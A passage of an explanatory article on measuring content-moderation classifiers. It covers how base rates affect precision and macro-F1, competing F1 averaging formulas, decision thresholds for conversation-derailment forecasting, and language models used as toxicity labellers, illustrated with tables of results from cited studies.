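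Dobi and colleagues get more out of each label by giving items with many views and high risk scores a greater chance of entering the sample. They correct for this when calculating the result by counting an item with ten times the chance one tenth as much. Every item keeps some chance of selection, even if existing models classify it as harmless. For three kinds of violation at Pinterest, the share of violations was 6 to 11 times as high in samples that used risk scores as in samples based on views alone. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) also used a classifier to sample Reddit comments more efficiently. It could give only an upper bound on the moderators' recall, because records of removed comments were incomplete and it had to assume that every removal was correct.

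Labelling errors matter more among rejected conversations because so few of them are toxic. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content, a labeller that wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless views will produce about as many false positives as true positives. On the invented platform, a labeller that wrongly marked 1% of the harmless rejected conversations would overstate the number of toxic ones by about two thirds, making the filter appear to miss far more than it does. If a separate check establishes the labeller's recall r and false positive rate f, the true toxic share can be calculated as (measured share − f) / (r − f).

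## Why the macro-averaged score can stay flat

When Leonidou and colleagues raised the minimum conversation length on Pleroma, DeTox-Fed's precision rose by 29 points, but its macro-F1 barely changed, from 68.2% to 67.6%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and here one rose while the other fell. When they made the labels more tolerant on Mastodon, the score that had risen on Pleroma fell and the other rose. The table shows the F1 score for each class, calculated from the published scores.

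| Experiment | Setting | Toxic F1 | Non-toxic F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleroma, minimum length | more than 1 post | 62% | 75% | 68.2% |
| | more than 5 posts | 71% | 68% | 69.7% |
| | at least 10 posts | 78% | 57% | 67.6% |
| Mastodon, tolerance | τ = 0.4 | 82% | 68% | 75.1% |
| | τ = 0.6 | 79% | 72% | 75.2% |
| | τ = 0.8 | 74% | 75% | 74.6% |

### Two precisions that move in opposite directions

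On Pleroma, DeTox-Fed's recall stayed near 72% and its estimated false positive rate near 33%, even though the base rate changed a lot. The next table shows how a classifier with exactly these rates would score at different base rates. Non-toxic precision is the share of unflagged conversations that are harmless.

| Base rate | Toxic precision | Non-toxic precision | Toxic F1 | Non-toxic F1 | Macro-F1 |
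|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% | 18% | 80% | 49% |
| 30% | 48% | 85% | 58% | 75% | 66% |
| 50% | 69% | 71% | 70% | 69% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% | 51% | 77% | 58% | 68% |
| 95% | 98% | 11% | 83% | 19% | 51% |

As the base rate rises, toxic precision rises too. But the classifier still misses 28% of toxic conversations, so more of them end up unflagged and non-toxic precision falls. Between base rates of 30% and 70%, the two changes nearly cancel.

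Leonidou and colleagues suggest that macro-F1 fell at the ten-post minimum because the filtered dataset was smaller and less representative. The change in base rate alone can explain the pattern. In their data, the base rate rose from an estimated 34% to 70%, which would raise the fixed classifier's toxic F1 from 61% to 77% and lower its non-toxic F1 from 74% to 58%. Both results are within about a point of DeTox-Fed's scores.

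The changes in the two F1 scores no longer cancel out when toxic conversations are rare. At a base rate of 50%, one more percentage point of toxic conversations raises this classifier's toxic F1 by 0.45 points and lowers its non-toxic F1 by 0.40. At 5%, the same increase raises toxic F1 by almost three points and lowers non-toxic F1 by only 0.15, because a few more missed toxic conversations hardly affect the non-toxic score when so many conversations are harmless.

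The range of base rates over which macro-F1 stays flat depends on the classifier. At the invented platform's strict threshold, where false alarms are rare, macro-F1 peaks at a base rate of about 9%. It is 78% at base rates of both 2% and 30%, although precision rises from 67% to 98% between them. So a detector with very few false alarms can have a flat macro-F1 even at fairly low base rates.

Macro-F1 does move when the error rates themselves change. With the length filter on Mastodon, it rose from 64.6% to 74.5%, as toxic F1 rose from 54% to 80% and non-toxic F1 fell from 75% to 69%. The higher base rate alone would have brought macro-F1 to about 66%, and the rest of the increase came from higher recall and fewer false positives. Because macro-F1 responds so little to the base rate in this range, it is useful for checking whether a detector has become better at telling the classes apart,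 but a moderator who wants to know how many flags will be wrong needs precision.

### Accuracy, micro-F1 and weighted F1

Other ways of averaging can hide more than macro-F1 does. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, the September 2026 study of fan communities around romance video games, lists several averages side by side. The next table gives its results for six detectors on Reddit posts. The last three are language models that received instructions and five examples.

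| Detector | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0% | 0% | 95% | 94% | 49% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 17% | 6% | 95% | 94% | 53% |
| Perspective | 25% | 39% | 93% | 94% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 10% | 97% | 96% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74% | 57% | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 78% | 99% | 99% | 89% |

COLD was built for Chinese and caught none of the toxic posts in these mostly English communities. Its accuracy was still 95%, two points higher than Perspective's, even though Perspective caught 39% of the toxic posts. A program that flagged nothing would have reached about 96%.

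The study also reports micro-F1, which adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of both classes and calculates a single F1 from the totals. Its micro-F1 and accuracy columns are identical, which is always the case when every post gets exactly one label, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) also notes. Each mistake is then a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so micro-F1 is 2 × correct / (2 × correct + 2 × wrong), which equals accuracy.

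If a comment can have several labels, micro-F1 and accuracy differ, but common labels still dominate micro-F1. *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (Gilda, Giovanini and colleagues, 2021) reports a best micro-F1 of 89% and a best macro-F1 of 68%. Of the 43,245 comments, 41,040 were labelled "healthy", and the other seven labels were all rare.

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, weighting each by class size. The Reddit scores imply that about 3.5% of the posts were toxic, so toxic F1 gets only about 3.5% of the weight. COLD and Perspective therefore tie at 94%. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that an additional error can sometimes raise weighted F1 and finds no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy.

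The best argument for using macro-F1 when toxic posts are rare is that it gives toxic F1 half the weight, which makes COLD's 49% a clear warning. On the study's Weibo posts, the choice of metric also changes the ranking. COLD has higher accuracy (91% against 85%), but Perspective has higher macro-F1 (68% against 64%). That comparison favours Perspective, because its threshold was chosen to maximise F1 on the same posts used to test it.

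A program that never flags anything gets a macro-F1 of about 49% on these posts, so a score of 49% doesn't mean a detector is halfway to perfect. Another language model in the study, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, caught 37% of the toxic posts and had a macro-F1 of 42%. It also flagged roughly 36% of the harmless posts, so it was barely better than chance. Neither detector is useful on this data, and the seven-point difference between their scores means very little.

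Macro-F1 also doesn't show which detector suits a platform. GPT-4o scored lower than Perspective, but nine in ten of its flags were correct. A platform that removes posts automatically might well prefer GPT-4o, even though it missed 90% of toxic posts.

### Is macro-F1 robust to imbalance?

Researchers often choose macro-F1 because their classes are unequal in size. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) test models that forecast whether a civil conversation will turn hostile. They report macro-F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve and describe both as robust to imbalanced datasets.

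Macro-F1 is robust in the sense that a detector that ignores the rare class can't get a high score. But "robust" could also mean that the score stays the same when only the base rate changes, which isn't true of either measure. Opitz proves this for macro-F1, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about both.

Precision-recall area is hard to compare across datasets because its chance level depends on the share of conversations that derail. Yuan and colleagues report that a random forecast scores 50% on their Wikipedia and Reddit data, where half the conversations derail, and 23.3% on GitHub, where fewer do. Their best model averaged 67.9% on Reddit and 66.8% on GitHub across different amounts of training data. The two scores are nearly equal, but the Reddit score is about 18 points above chance and the GitHub score is more than 43 points above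 it.

The reported random macro-F1 is 50% on every dataset. On the GitHub dataset, this holds only for a program that flags 23% of conversations at random, matching the base rate. Flagging half at random gives 46%, and flagging none gives 43%. Opitz points out that average recall, by contrast, is 50% for any random guessing between two classes.

Macro-F1 and the precision-recall area also measure different things. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on GitHub and tested them on Reddit, every model's macro-F1 was between 34% and 36%. Giving every conversation the same verdict would score 33%. The precision-recall areas were 54% to 58%, somewhat better than chance, and the model with the largest area had the lowest macro-F1. They explain that macro-F1 also falls when a threshold chosen on one dataset fails on another, while the precision-recall area doesn't depend on a single threshold.

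A change in base rate can even reverse a ranking. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) warns that this can happen with the area under the precision-recall curve, and an example from Collot and colleagues shows that it can also happen with macro-F1. They compared two classifiers that detect safety violations in chatbot answers, using 1,000 answers, 83 of which were violations.

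| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Macro-F1 at the actual base rate of 8.3% | 68% | 71% |
| Macro-F1 at a base rate of 50% (calculated) | 81% | 74% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases left unflagged. It doesn't depend on the base rate. Collot and colleagues recommend it for classifiers that measure whether one chatbot breaks the rules more often than another. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (recall − false positive rate), so a classifier with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the true difference.

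Balanced accuracy gives one percentage point of recall the same weight as one point of the false positive rate, so on the invented platform, missing 20 toxic conversations lowers the score as much as flagging 980 harmless ones. The lenient threshold therefore has the higher balanced accuracy, 87.5% against 75%, although only a quarter of its flags are correct. Macro-F1 is higher at the strict threshold, 78% against 67%. Neither score reflects how serious a missed conversation or a false alarm is for the platform.

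The belief that certain scores suit imbalanced data is common and often poorly supported. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers for a related claim, that the precision-recall area is better than the ROC area when one class is rare. Papers often made this claim without a citation or cited work that does not argue for it. Opitz read the overview papers of 42 research competitions in language processing, where macro-F1 was the most common measure. Nearly three quarters gave no argument for their choice of measure or only appealed to custom.

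### Two formulas with the same name

Two different calculations go by the name macro-F1. The usual one averages the F1 scores of the two classes. The other averages the precision of the two classes, averages their recall, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages:

**alternative macro-F1 = 2 × mean precision × mean recall / (mean precision + mean recall)**

For the fixed classifier with 72% recall and a 33% false positive rate, the two macro-F1 formulas agree almost exactly at a base rate of 50%. At 5%, the usual formula, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes, gives 49%. The alternative takes the harmonic mean of mean precision, (10.3% + 97.8%) / 2 = 54.1%, and mean recall, (72% + 67%) / 2 = 69.5%, which gives 61%.

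*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the alternative is never lower than the usual formula and can be up to 50 points higher. The gap is widest when one class has high precision and low recall and the other has the reverse. In one of the paper's examples, restated here for toxicity, a detector flags all 100 toxic conversations and 10,000 of 10,100 harmless ones. The usual macro-F1 is 2%, but the alternative is 50%, because the toxic class's perfect recall offsets the harmless class's recall of about 1%.

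The formulas can also rank two classifiers differently. Opitz and Burst recommend the usual formula and ask researchers to at least state which one they used. Opitz later checked competition papers and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their measure. In one competition, a team developed its system without knowing that the organisers used the other macro-F1 formula.

Leonidou and colleagues do not give a formula either, but their results show that they used the usual one. On the balanced Pleroma test set, GraphNLI with the default rule had 61.1% precision and 96.5% recall. They report a macro-F1 of 64.6%, which matches the usual formula, while the alternative would give 71.7%.

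### Pooling conversations or averaging over servers

When a system runs on many servers, researchers can pool all conversations and calculate one macro-F1, or calculate it for each server and average the results. Suppose the fixed classifier runs on two equally large servers with base rates of 20% and 93%. These are the rates at which an "any toxic post" rule would label ten-post conversations toxic on two of the Pleroma servers, if posts were independent. Macro-F1 is 62% on the first server and 54% on the second, an average of 58%. Pooling the same verdicts gives a base rate of 56.5% and a macro-F1 of 69%.

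Server size matters too, because pooled figures for the Fediverse would mostly describe the largest servers. An average over servers is a better guide to what the owner of a small one can expect. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) shows the same effect in a constructed example with 700 measurements from ten people. Accuracy is 86% when the measurements are pooled and 69% when it is averaged over people, because the classifier did well on three people who supplied many of the measurements.

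Averages over small servers can also depend on how the software handles a missing class. For example, a server might have 100 test conversations, none of them toxic, and a detector that flags nothing. Toxic F1 is then 0 divided by 0. Baygin and colleagues show that the library scikit-learn leaves an absent class out of the average by default, but can count it as zero if the user lists the classes in advance. The server's macro-F1 is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. If the detector makes one false flag, macro-F1 is about 50% under either setting.

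Leonidou and colleagues do not say whether they pooled the conversations in their main experiments. The preceding sections' estimates of DeTox-Fed's base rates and false positive rates assume they did. If they instead averaged scores across servers with very different base rates, the estimates could be quite inaccurate. In the two-server example, applying the same method to averaged scores gives a false positive rate of 56%, but the true rate is 33%.

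### What a report should give

Most of these problems disappear if researchers publish the counts of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Readers can then calculate any of the averages, the base rate and both error rates.

Rounded percentages are a poor substitute because they can leave the base rate uncertain. Baygin and colleagues give an example with an accuracy of 0.89, a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10. With two decimals, these figures fit any base rate from 0% to 20%, while four decimals narrow the range to between 9.9% and 10.1%.

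Counts also make mistakes easier to find. The otome study reports that 18.5% of its labelled Weibo posts were toxic and that COLD caught 20% of the toxic posts. The toxic posts COLD missed would then make up about 15% of all posts, so its accuracy could be at most about 85%, but the study reports 91%. COLD's scores fit a toxic share of about 11%. Without the counts, a reader can't tell which figure is wrong or whether the figures describe different sets of posts.

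Researchers should report the threshold next to the counts, along with how they chose it and on which data. Baygin and colleagues' checklist includes all of this, plus the averaging rule, the unit of evaluation and the software settings. For toxic conversations, readers also need to know the definition used for the reference labels and any filter used to select the conversations the detector scored.

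Opitz recommends reporting recall for each class. With two classes, this is equivalent to reporting recall and the false positive rate, which together with the base rate determine precision.

A good report for the invented platform could simply state that the classifier scored 100,000 conversations with no minimum length, that 2,000 of them were toxic under the stated definition, and that at the strict threshold it flagged 1,000 of the toxic ones and 490 of the others. It would also give the threshold's value and explain how the platform chose it. The owner of a quieter platform, where only 0.5% of conversations are toxic, could then calculate that about one flag in three would be correct there at the same error rates.

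## Deciding while the conversation is still going on

A detector that flags toxic comments can help moderators only after those comments are posted. Derailment forecasting tries to predict, while a conversation is still civil, whether it will turn into a personal attack. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), the first study of the problem, looked for early signs in how politely people opened a conversation. The main difficulty, which the study also found, is that some conversations seemed headed for an attack to both the models and human readers but stayed civil because the participants kept calm or made amends.

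### One verdict from many forecasts

The GitHub forecasts of Imran and colleagues used the comments before the first toxic one, but in a live conversation nobody knows when an attack will come, or whether it will. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, call this the unknown horizon. Their model CRAFT therefore gives a new probability of derailment after every comment. The first probability above the decision threshold triggers an alert, and that alert is the verdict on the whole conversation:

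**flag the conversation if the highest of its forecasts is above the threshold**

An alert is a true positive if the conversation later derails and a false positive if it never does, even if the forecast drops again straight away. Suppose the threshold is 0.65 and a conversation that stays civil gets forecasts of 0.20, 0.35, 0.71, 0.40 and 0.25. Four of the five are below the threshold, but the 0.71 triggers an alert, so the conversation counts as a false positive. Longer conversations give more chances for this mistake, as they do under an "any toxic post" rule.

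In discussions between Wikipedia editors, CRAFT's correct alerts came an average of three comments before the attack, and more than half came at least three hours before it. But CRAFT also flagged 44% of the calm Wikipedia conversations and 51% of the calm ones on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions.

### A benchmark of 13 models

Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, compared 13 models on 19,578 ChangeMyView conversations. Half ended with a comment that a moderator removed for being rude or hostile. The researchers paired each of these conversations with a calm one of similar length under the same original post. They trained every model on this task and chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on separate validation data. The table shows six models. "Warning" is the average number of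 comments between a correct alert and the attack, and the last column gives the accuracy without tuning the threshold.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Warning | Accuracy | Accuracy, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 59.4% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 | 62.8% | not reported |
| RoBERTa-large | 67.1% | 73.4% | 36.1% | 4.2 | 68.6% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 73.2% | 33.2% | 4.0 | 70.0% | 66.5% |
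| Phi4 14B | 67.7% | 78.4% | 37.5% | 4.1 | 70.5% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.8% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 | 70.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma2 9B | 69.1% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 | 71.0% | 67.4% |

Google's Gemma2 had the highest accuracy, though it flagged a third of the calm conversations. All 13 models are small by 2026 standards, and a much larger one might do better.

About half of Gemma2's false alarms were temporary. Tran and colleagues counted how often a model raised an alert but its last forecast was back below the threshold. Calm conversations where this happened with Gemma2 made up 8.4% of the test set, and all its false alarms made up 17.1%.

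In another 6.6% of the test set, the forecast dropped back below the threshold after an alert, but the conversation derailed anyway. If only the last forecast had counted, Gemma2's false positive rate would have been about 17% and its recall 63%. A live system can't use that rule because nobody knows in advance which comment will be the last before an attack.

The models also seem to react mostly to the latest comment. When Tran and colleagues hid all the earlier ones, Gemma2's accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 68.7%.

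### Why the best threshold is above 0.5

Tuning the threshold added 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points of accuracy for the six best models, enough to change the ranking. Without tuning, Phi4 would have come first, and Gemma2 would have done worse than a tuned RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model from 2019. Tran and colleagues point out that later studies did not mention whether they had tuned their thresholds, which may explain why published results for the same model differ so much.

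The researchers trained each of the six models five times, which gave 30 tuned thresholds. Of these, 28 were above 0.5, and the mean was 0.65.

Tran and colleagues hypothesize that high thresholds compensate for a mismatch between training and use. In training, a model is given each conversation only once, just before its final comment. If two people insult each other and then make up, the model gets the insults together with the apology and learns that this conversation ends well. It is never trained on the same conversation cut off right after the insults. In use, it has to make a forecast at that point, and it overestimates the risk. The high thresholds fit this hypothesis, but they would also fit other causes.

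Another cause is that later comments add information. Suppose 100 conversations all have a forecast of 0.6 after the second comment, and the forecast is perfectly calibrated, so 60 of them will derail. After the third comment, the forecast rises to 0.9 for half of them and falls to 0.3 for the rest, and it is still perfectly calibrated. A threshold of 0.5 flags all 100 conversations at the second comment, and 60 of those flags are correct. A threshold of 0.65 flags only the 50 conversations that reach 0.9. Of these, 45 derail, and 35 of the 50 unflagged conversations do not, so 80 verdicts are correct. The higher threshold misses 15 conversations that derail, and its alerts come one comment later. So even a model without the training problem could need a threshold above 0.5.

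One remedy for the mismatch is to train on unfinished conversations as well. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) tried this in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*. On high-quality data, the alerts came earlier and F1 fell slightly, but on noisier data the method seriously hurt performance. One difficulty is that the only available label describes how the conversation ended, so a friendly opening counts as an example of derailment if a fight broke out ten comments later.

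### Precision when few conversations derail

Gemma2's precision of 69.1% depends on a test set in which half the conversations derail. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had already warned that practical use calls for a stricter threshold because derailment is fairly rare. The next table changes only the base rate, with Gemma2's recall and false positive rate held fixed.

| Share of conversations that derail | Correct alerts per 100,000 conversations | False alerts | Precision |
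|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38,050 | 17,100 | 69% |
| 5% | 3,805 | 32,490 | 10% |
| 1% | 761 | 33,858 | 2% |

At a base rate of 1%, a moderator would have to look at about 45 flagged conversations to find one that was going to derail. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 34.2% to 4.0% at a base rate of 5%, and to less than 0.8% at a base rate of 1%.

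These estimates may be too pessimistic. The calm conversations in the benchmark come from the same discussions as the derailing ones and are about as long, so they are probably harder to recognise than ordinary calm conversations. A thread of gardening advice, for example, would rarely set off an alarm. Some of the false alarms may also be reasonable, because moderators do not remove every hostile comment.

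A study whose calm conversations were easier to recognize still found many false alarms. In *Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms*, Shala, Mandl and colleagues (2026) tried to detect waves of collective outrage in Reddit threads. Most of their calm threads came from science forums, while none of the outraged ones did. They used the language model GPT-4o mini to reassess each growing thread after every five comments, up to the hundredth. The model raised an alert once its estimates of negativity, escalation and the number of hostile participants were all high enough and it classified the thread as an emerging or ongoing firestorm. They also used the model to classify complete threads.

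| When the model decides | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 5% of threads were firestorms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the thread grows | 82% | 98% | 22% | 19% |
| After reading the whole thread | 95% | 88% | 5% | 48% |

The last column is again calculated with fixed error rates. The early alerts came after fewer than nine comments on average, when the typical outraged thread still had more than 90% of its comments to come, but the false positive rate was about four times as high. Deciding early explains only part of the increase, because Shala and colleagues chose the early thresholds with a formula that gave recall twice the weight of the false positive rate. The tests were also small, with 120 threads in the early one and 200 in the other, and a single person labelled them all.

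### Thresholds that rise and forecasts that average

Stoop, Kunneman and colleagues (2019) made one of the first attempts to adapt the decision to the stage of a conversation. In *Detecting harassment in real time as conversations develop*, they studied chat from 5,000 matches of the online game League of Legends to find toxic players early enough in a match to warn or mute them. The reference labels came from the game's community, which had voted on reported players and found 10.3% of those in the data toxic.

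Every time a player wrote something, the classifier scored all of that player's messages so far. With a fixed threshold, recall rose during the match because there was more evidence against the toxic players. Precision fell because the other players had also written more that the classifier could misread. The threshold with the best F1 therefore started low and rose as the match went on. Stoop and colleagues called this a sliding threshold. Its best rate of increase depended on the amount of training data.

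The best threshold for each moment was found afterward from the test results, so no schedule fixed in advance was tested. A sliding threshold also applies the same cutoff to every conversation of the same length. It can make a system more cautious at the fortieth message than at the fourth, but it can't help the system distinguish an insult that starts a fight from one that the other players laugh off.

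Averaging the forecasts also reduces the effect of spikes. Yuan and colleagues criticise the first-crossing rule because it lets a single odd forecast decide the verdict, and they also scored their models on the mean of all forecasts in a conversation. In the calm example above, the mean is 0.38, and the false alarm disappears. But a conversation with forecasts of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90 has a mean of only 0.34, although the last forecast is a clear warning.

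Averaging forecasts had no consistent advantage in their tests. RoBERTa-large had a slightly lower macro-F1 with averaging than with the first-crossing rule on all three datasets. Their own best model did better with averaging on Wikipedia and GitHub but worse on Reddit. The mean of all forecasts is also available only once the conversation is over, so a live system would have to use a running average, which responds slowly to sudden changes in mood.

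### How people decide when to wait

Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, turned the task into a game to see how people handle it. Nine student volunteers read ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time. After each comment, they could either reveal the next one or guess that the conversation would derail. They had to guess before the attack appeared, and they learned after each conversation whether they had been right. After a warm-up, each volunteer played two rounds of ten conversations. The game used 84 different conversations. Half of the conversations derailed.

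| | False positive rate | Recall | Warning, in comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, first round | 24.4% | 48.9% | 2.6 |
| Volunteers, second round | 15.6% | 55.6% | shorter than in the first round |

On the same conversations, Gemma2 had a false positive rate of 36.2%, more than twice that of the volunteers in the second round. The volunteers were only about as accurate as Gemma2 overall, because they missed more of the conversations that derailed. Their false positive rate is uncertain because it is based on 7 false alarms in 45 judgments of calm conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 29%.

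The volunteers seem to have been better than Gemma2 at choosing when to raise an alert. Gemma2's forecast dropped after the next comment in 61% of the cases where Gemma2 had raised an alert, but in only 24% of the cases where a volunteer had. The volunteers were not simply stricter, since Gemma2's forecast averaged 0.61 when they guessed that a conversation would derail, lower than the 0.72 at which Gemma2 raised its own alerts.

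Kim and colleagues conclude that people hold back when they expect the tension to pass. Part of the gap between 61% and 24% would probably appear even if people did not do this, because Gemma2 raises an alert exactly when its own forecast is unusually high, and unusually high values tend to be followed by lower ones. The volunteers never saw the forecast, so their guesses did not coincide with its peaks in the same way.

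Comparing only Gemma2's false alarms avoids most of this problem, and the difference is then much smaller. The forecast dropped after 78.6% of the false alarms that volunteers had avoided by waiting, compared with 71.6% of all Gemma2's false alarms.

### Simulating the next reply

Kim and colleagues then built a similar kind of patience into the forecaster. Their system, which they call selective deferral, works as follows:

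1. Gemma2 gives a forecast after each comment. If it is below the threshold, nothing happens.
2. If it is above the threshold, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on ChangeMyView writes ten possible next replies.
3. Gemma2 makes a new forecast for each of the ten, as if somebody had really posted that reply.
4. If at least eight of the ten forecasts are back below the threshold, the system waits for the real next comment. Otherwise it raises the alert.

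In one conversation about whether people should call a film star's relationships creepy, one participant asked another a pointed question, and the forecast rose to 0.65. Nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the system waited. The question turned out to be sincere, the forecast dropped to 0.50, and the conversation stayed civil.

In another conversation, about religion, one participant told another off for adding nothing to the discussion. Again the forecast was 0.65, nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, and the system waited. The real reply was a reworded argument that ended with a sarcastic remark, which none of the simulations had predicted. The forecast fell and never crossed the threshold again, but the conversation still ended in an attack. The system simulates only the next reply, so it can be right about that reply and still miss a later attack.

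The next table gives the results on the full test set, averaged over five training runs.

| Decision rule | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2, alert at first crossing | 69.1% | 76.1% | 34.3% | 70.9% |
| With selective deferral | 72.1% | 68.4% | 26.7% | 70.9% |
| With random deferral | 70.0% | 69.0% | 30.2% | 69.4% |
| With the average forecast over the simulated replies | 68.1% | 76.6% | 36.2% | 70.2% |
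| Stricter fixed threshold, no deferral | 71.5% | 66.8% | 26.7% | 70.0% |

Selective deferral cut the false positive rate by 7.6 percentage points and recall by 7.7, so accuracy on this balanced set stayed the same. The simulated replies carry useful information, because deferring at random left more false alarms at almost the same recall. The forecast dropped after 83.5% of the selective deferrals, compared with 55.3% of Gemma2's alerts in general.

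The last row matters most for judging the method. Kim and colleagues searched the test set for a fixed threshold with the same false positive rate, which no real platform could do. That threshold caught 66.8% of the derailing conversations, compared with 68.4% for selective deferral. A stricter threshold alone would therefore have removed just as many false alarms, and the simulations added 1.6 points of recall, or roughly 30 of about 2,000 derailing conversations. Most of the change comes from trading recall for fewer false alarms, as any stricter threshold does, and only a small part comes from improving that tradeoff.

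Selective deferral probably does give slightly higher recall than a fixed threshold on this data. Kim and colleagues varied the number of calm replies needed for a deferral and compared each of nine settings with a matched fixed threshold. Selective deferral had higher recall in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. The comparisons use the same models and conversations, though, so they are not independent.

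Most of the volunteers' advantage in false alarms could come from a stricter operating point, even if they reached it in a different way. When set to wait longest, the system had a false positive rate of 16.8% and a recall of 51.3%. A fixed threshold gave similar results, with a false positive rate of 16.6% and a recall of 49.8%. In their second round, the volunteers had a false positive rate of 15.6% and a recall of 55.6%, a recall advantage of only two or three derailing conversations out of 45.

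Better timing could still raise recall considerably. If only Gemma2's last forecast counted, the model would catch about 63% of derailing conversations with a false positive rate of 17%. At that rate, a fixed threshold and selective deferral each catch at least ten percentage points fewer. Moderators could not use all of this gain, because an alert one comment before the attack leaves them little time to act.

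On the Wikipedia conversations, selective deferral did slightly worse than the best fixed threshold. Its false positive rate was 35.3%, compared with 33.5% for the fixed threshold, and its recall was 71.6%, compared with 72.6%. Kim and colleagues expected little benefit there because the dataset's creators had excluded conversations with rude comments before the final one, which left few tense moments from which a conversation could recover. The method's value on another platform would depend on how often tense conversations there calm down.

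Precision stays low when derailments are rare, even with deferral or simulation. If 1% of conversations derailed and the error rates stayed the same, selective deferral would raise Gemma2's precision from 2.2% to 2.5%. Per 100,000 conversations, it would prevent about 7,500 false alarms but miss 77 more derailments. Even at the volunteers' error rates, precision would be only 3.5%.

### Warnings that can disappear

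The first-crossing rule suits a system that calls in a moderator, because nobody can undo the interruption, but it suits a changing display less well. In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) tested ConvoWizard, a browser extension that warned ChangeMyView users when they began a reply if CRAFT's forecast was above 0.55. As they typed, the extension updated its estimate every five seconds and showed whether their draft was likely to raise or lower the tension.

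If a conversation calmed down, the next person to reply saw no warning, but the benchmark's scoring would still count the conversation as a false positive. Tran and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how well a forecaster corrects itself, by taking the share of conversations in which it rightly withdraws an alert and subtracting the share in which it wrongly does so. Mistral scored 2.9 points on this measure and Gemma2 scored 1.8, although their accuracy was almost the same.

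Even so, Kim and colleagues report that 62% of ConvoWizard's users described false positives as a common problem. Most participants still found the tool helpful, but the 47 who completed the first phase were volunteers and may have cared more about civility than the average user. In a second phase, which 14 people completed, the extension showed its warnings in a random half of the discussions. Participants spent 9% longer on their replies in tense conversations when they saw the warning.

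## Language models that return a label instead of a score

A platform can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a conversation is toxic and use its one-word answer as the verdict. The prompt contains the conversation, a definition of toxicity and perhaps a few labelled examples. Like any other classifier, such a system has an operating point, with a recall and a false positive rate, but it has no threshold that a moderator can raise or lower.

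A language model that returns only a label still applies a threshold. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. With randomness switched off, it outputs the most probable one. If "toxic" and "non-toxic" are the only likely answers, the model answers "toxic" whenever that label has more than half of their combined probability. The prompt changes these probabilities but not the 50% cut-off. A broad definition of toxicity pushes more conversations above 50%, and an instruction to answer "non-toxic" when in doubt pushes borderline ones below it.

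Details that should not matter can have the same effect. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked language models to label about 1,400 short texts, half of them harmful, by answering A to flag a text or B to leave it alone. With identical instructions, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) flagged 85% of the harmless texts, while OLMo 2 (7 billion) flagged 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Hu then swapped the two letters for four models on three of the study's datasets. In 4 of the 12 cases, the swap changed which of the two errors the model made more often. Rewording the instructions did this in only one case.

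### Seven models with the same instructions

Leonidou and colleagues compared DeTox-Fed with seven language models. For each server, they gave the language models 20 labelled conversations from that server as examples, half of them toxic. The models then classified 100 other conversations from the same server, again half toxic, all with at least ten posts. The next table gives the results, averaged over three random selections of ten servers. The share of conversations flagged is calculated from precision and recall.

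| Model | Pleroma: precision / recall | Pleroma: flagged | Mastodon: precision / recall | Mastodon: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% / 41% | 26% | 70% / 71% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84% / 53% | 31% | 85% / 60% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77% / 49% | 32% | 76% / 75% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77% / 49% | 32% | 76% / 64% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% / 63% | 39% | 78% / 83% | 53% |
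| GPT-5.4 mini | 76% / 59% | 39% | 70% / 83% | 60% |
| Dolphin 3 | 64% / 69% | 54% | 59% / 87% | 73% |

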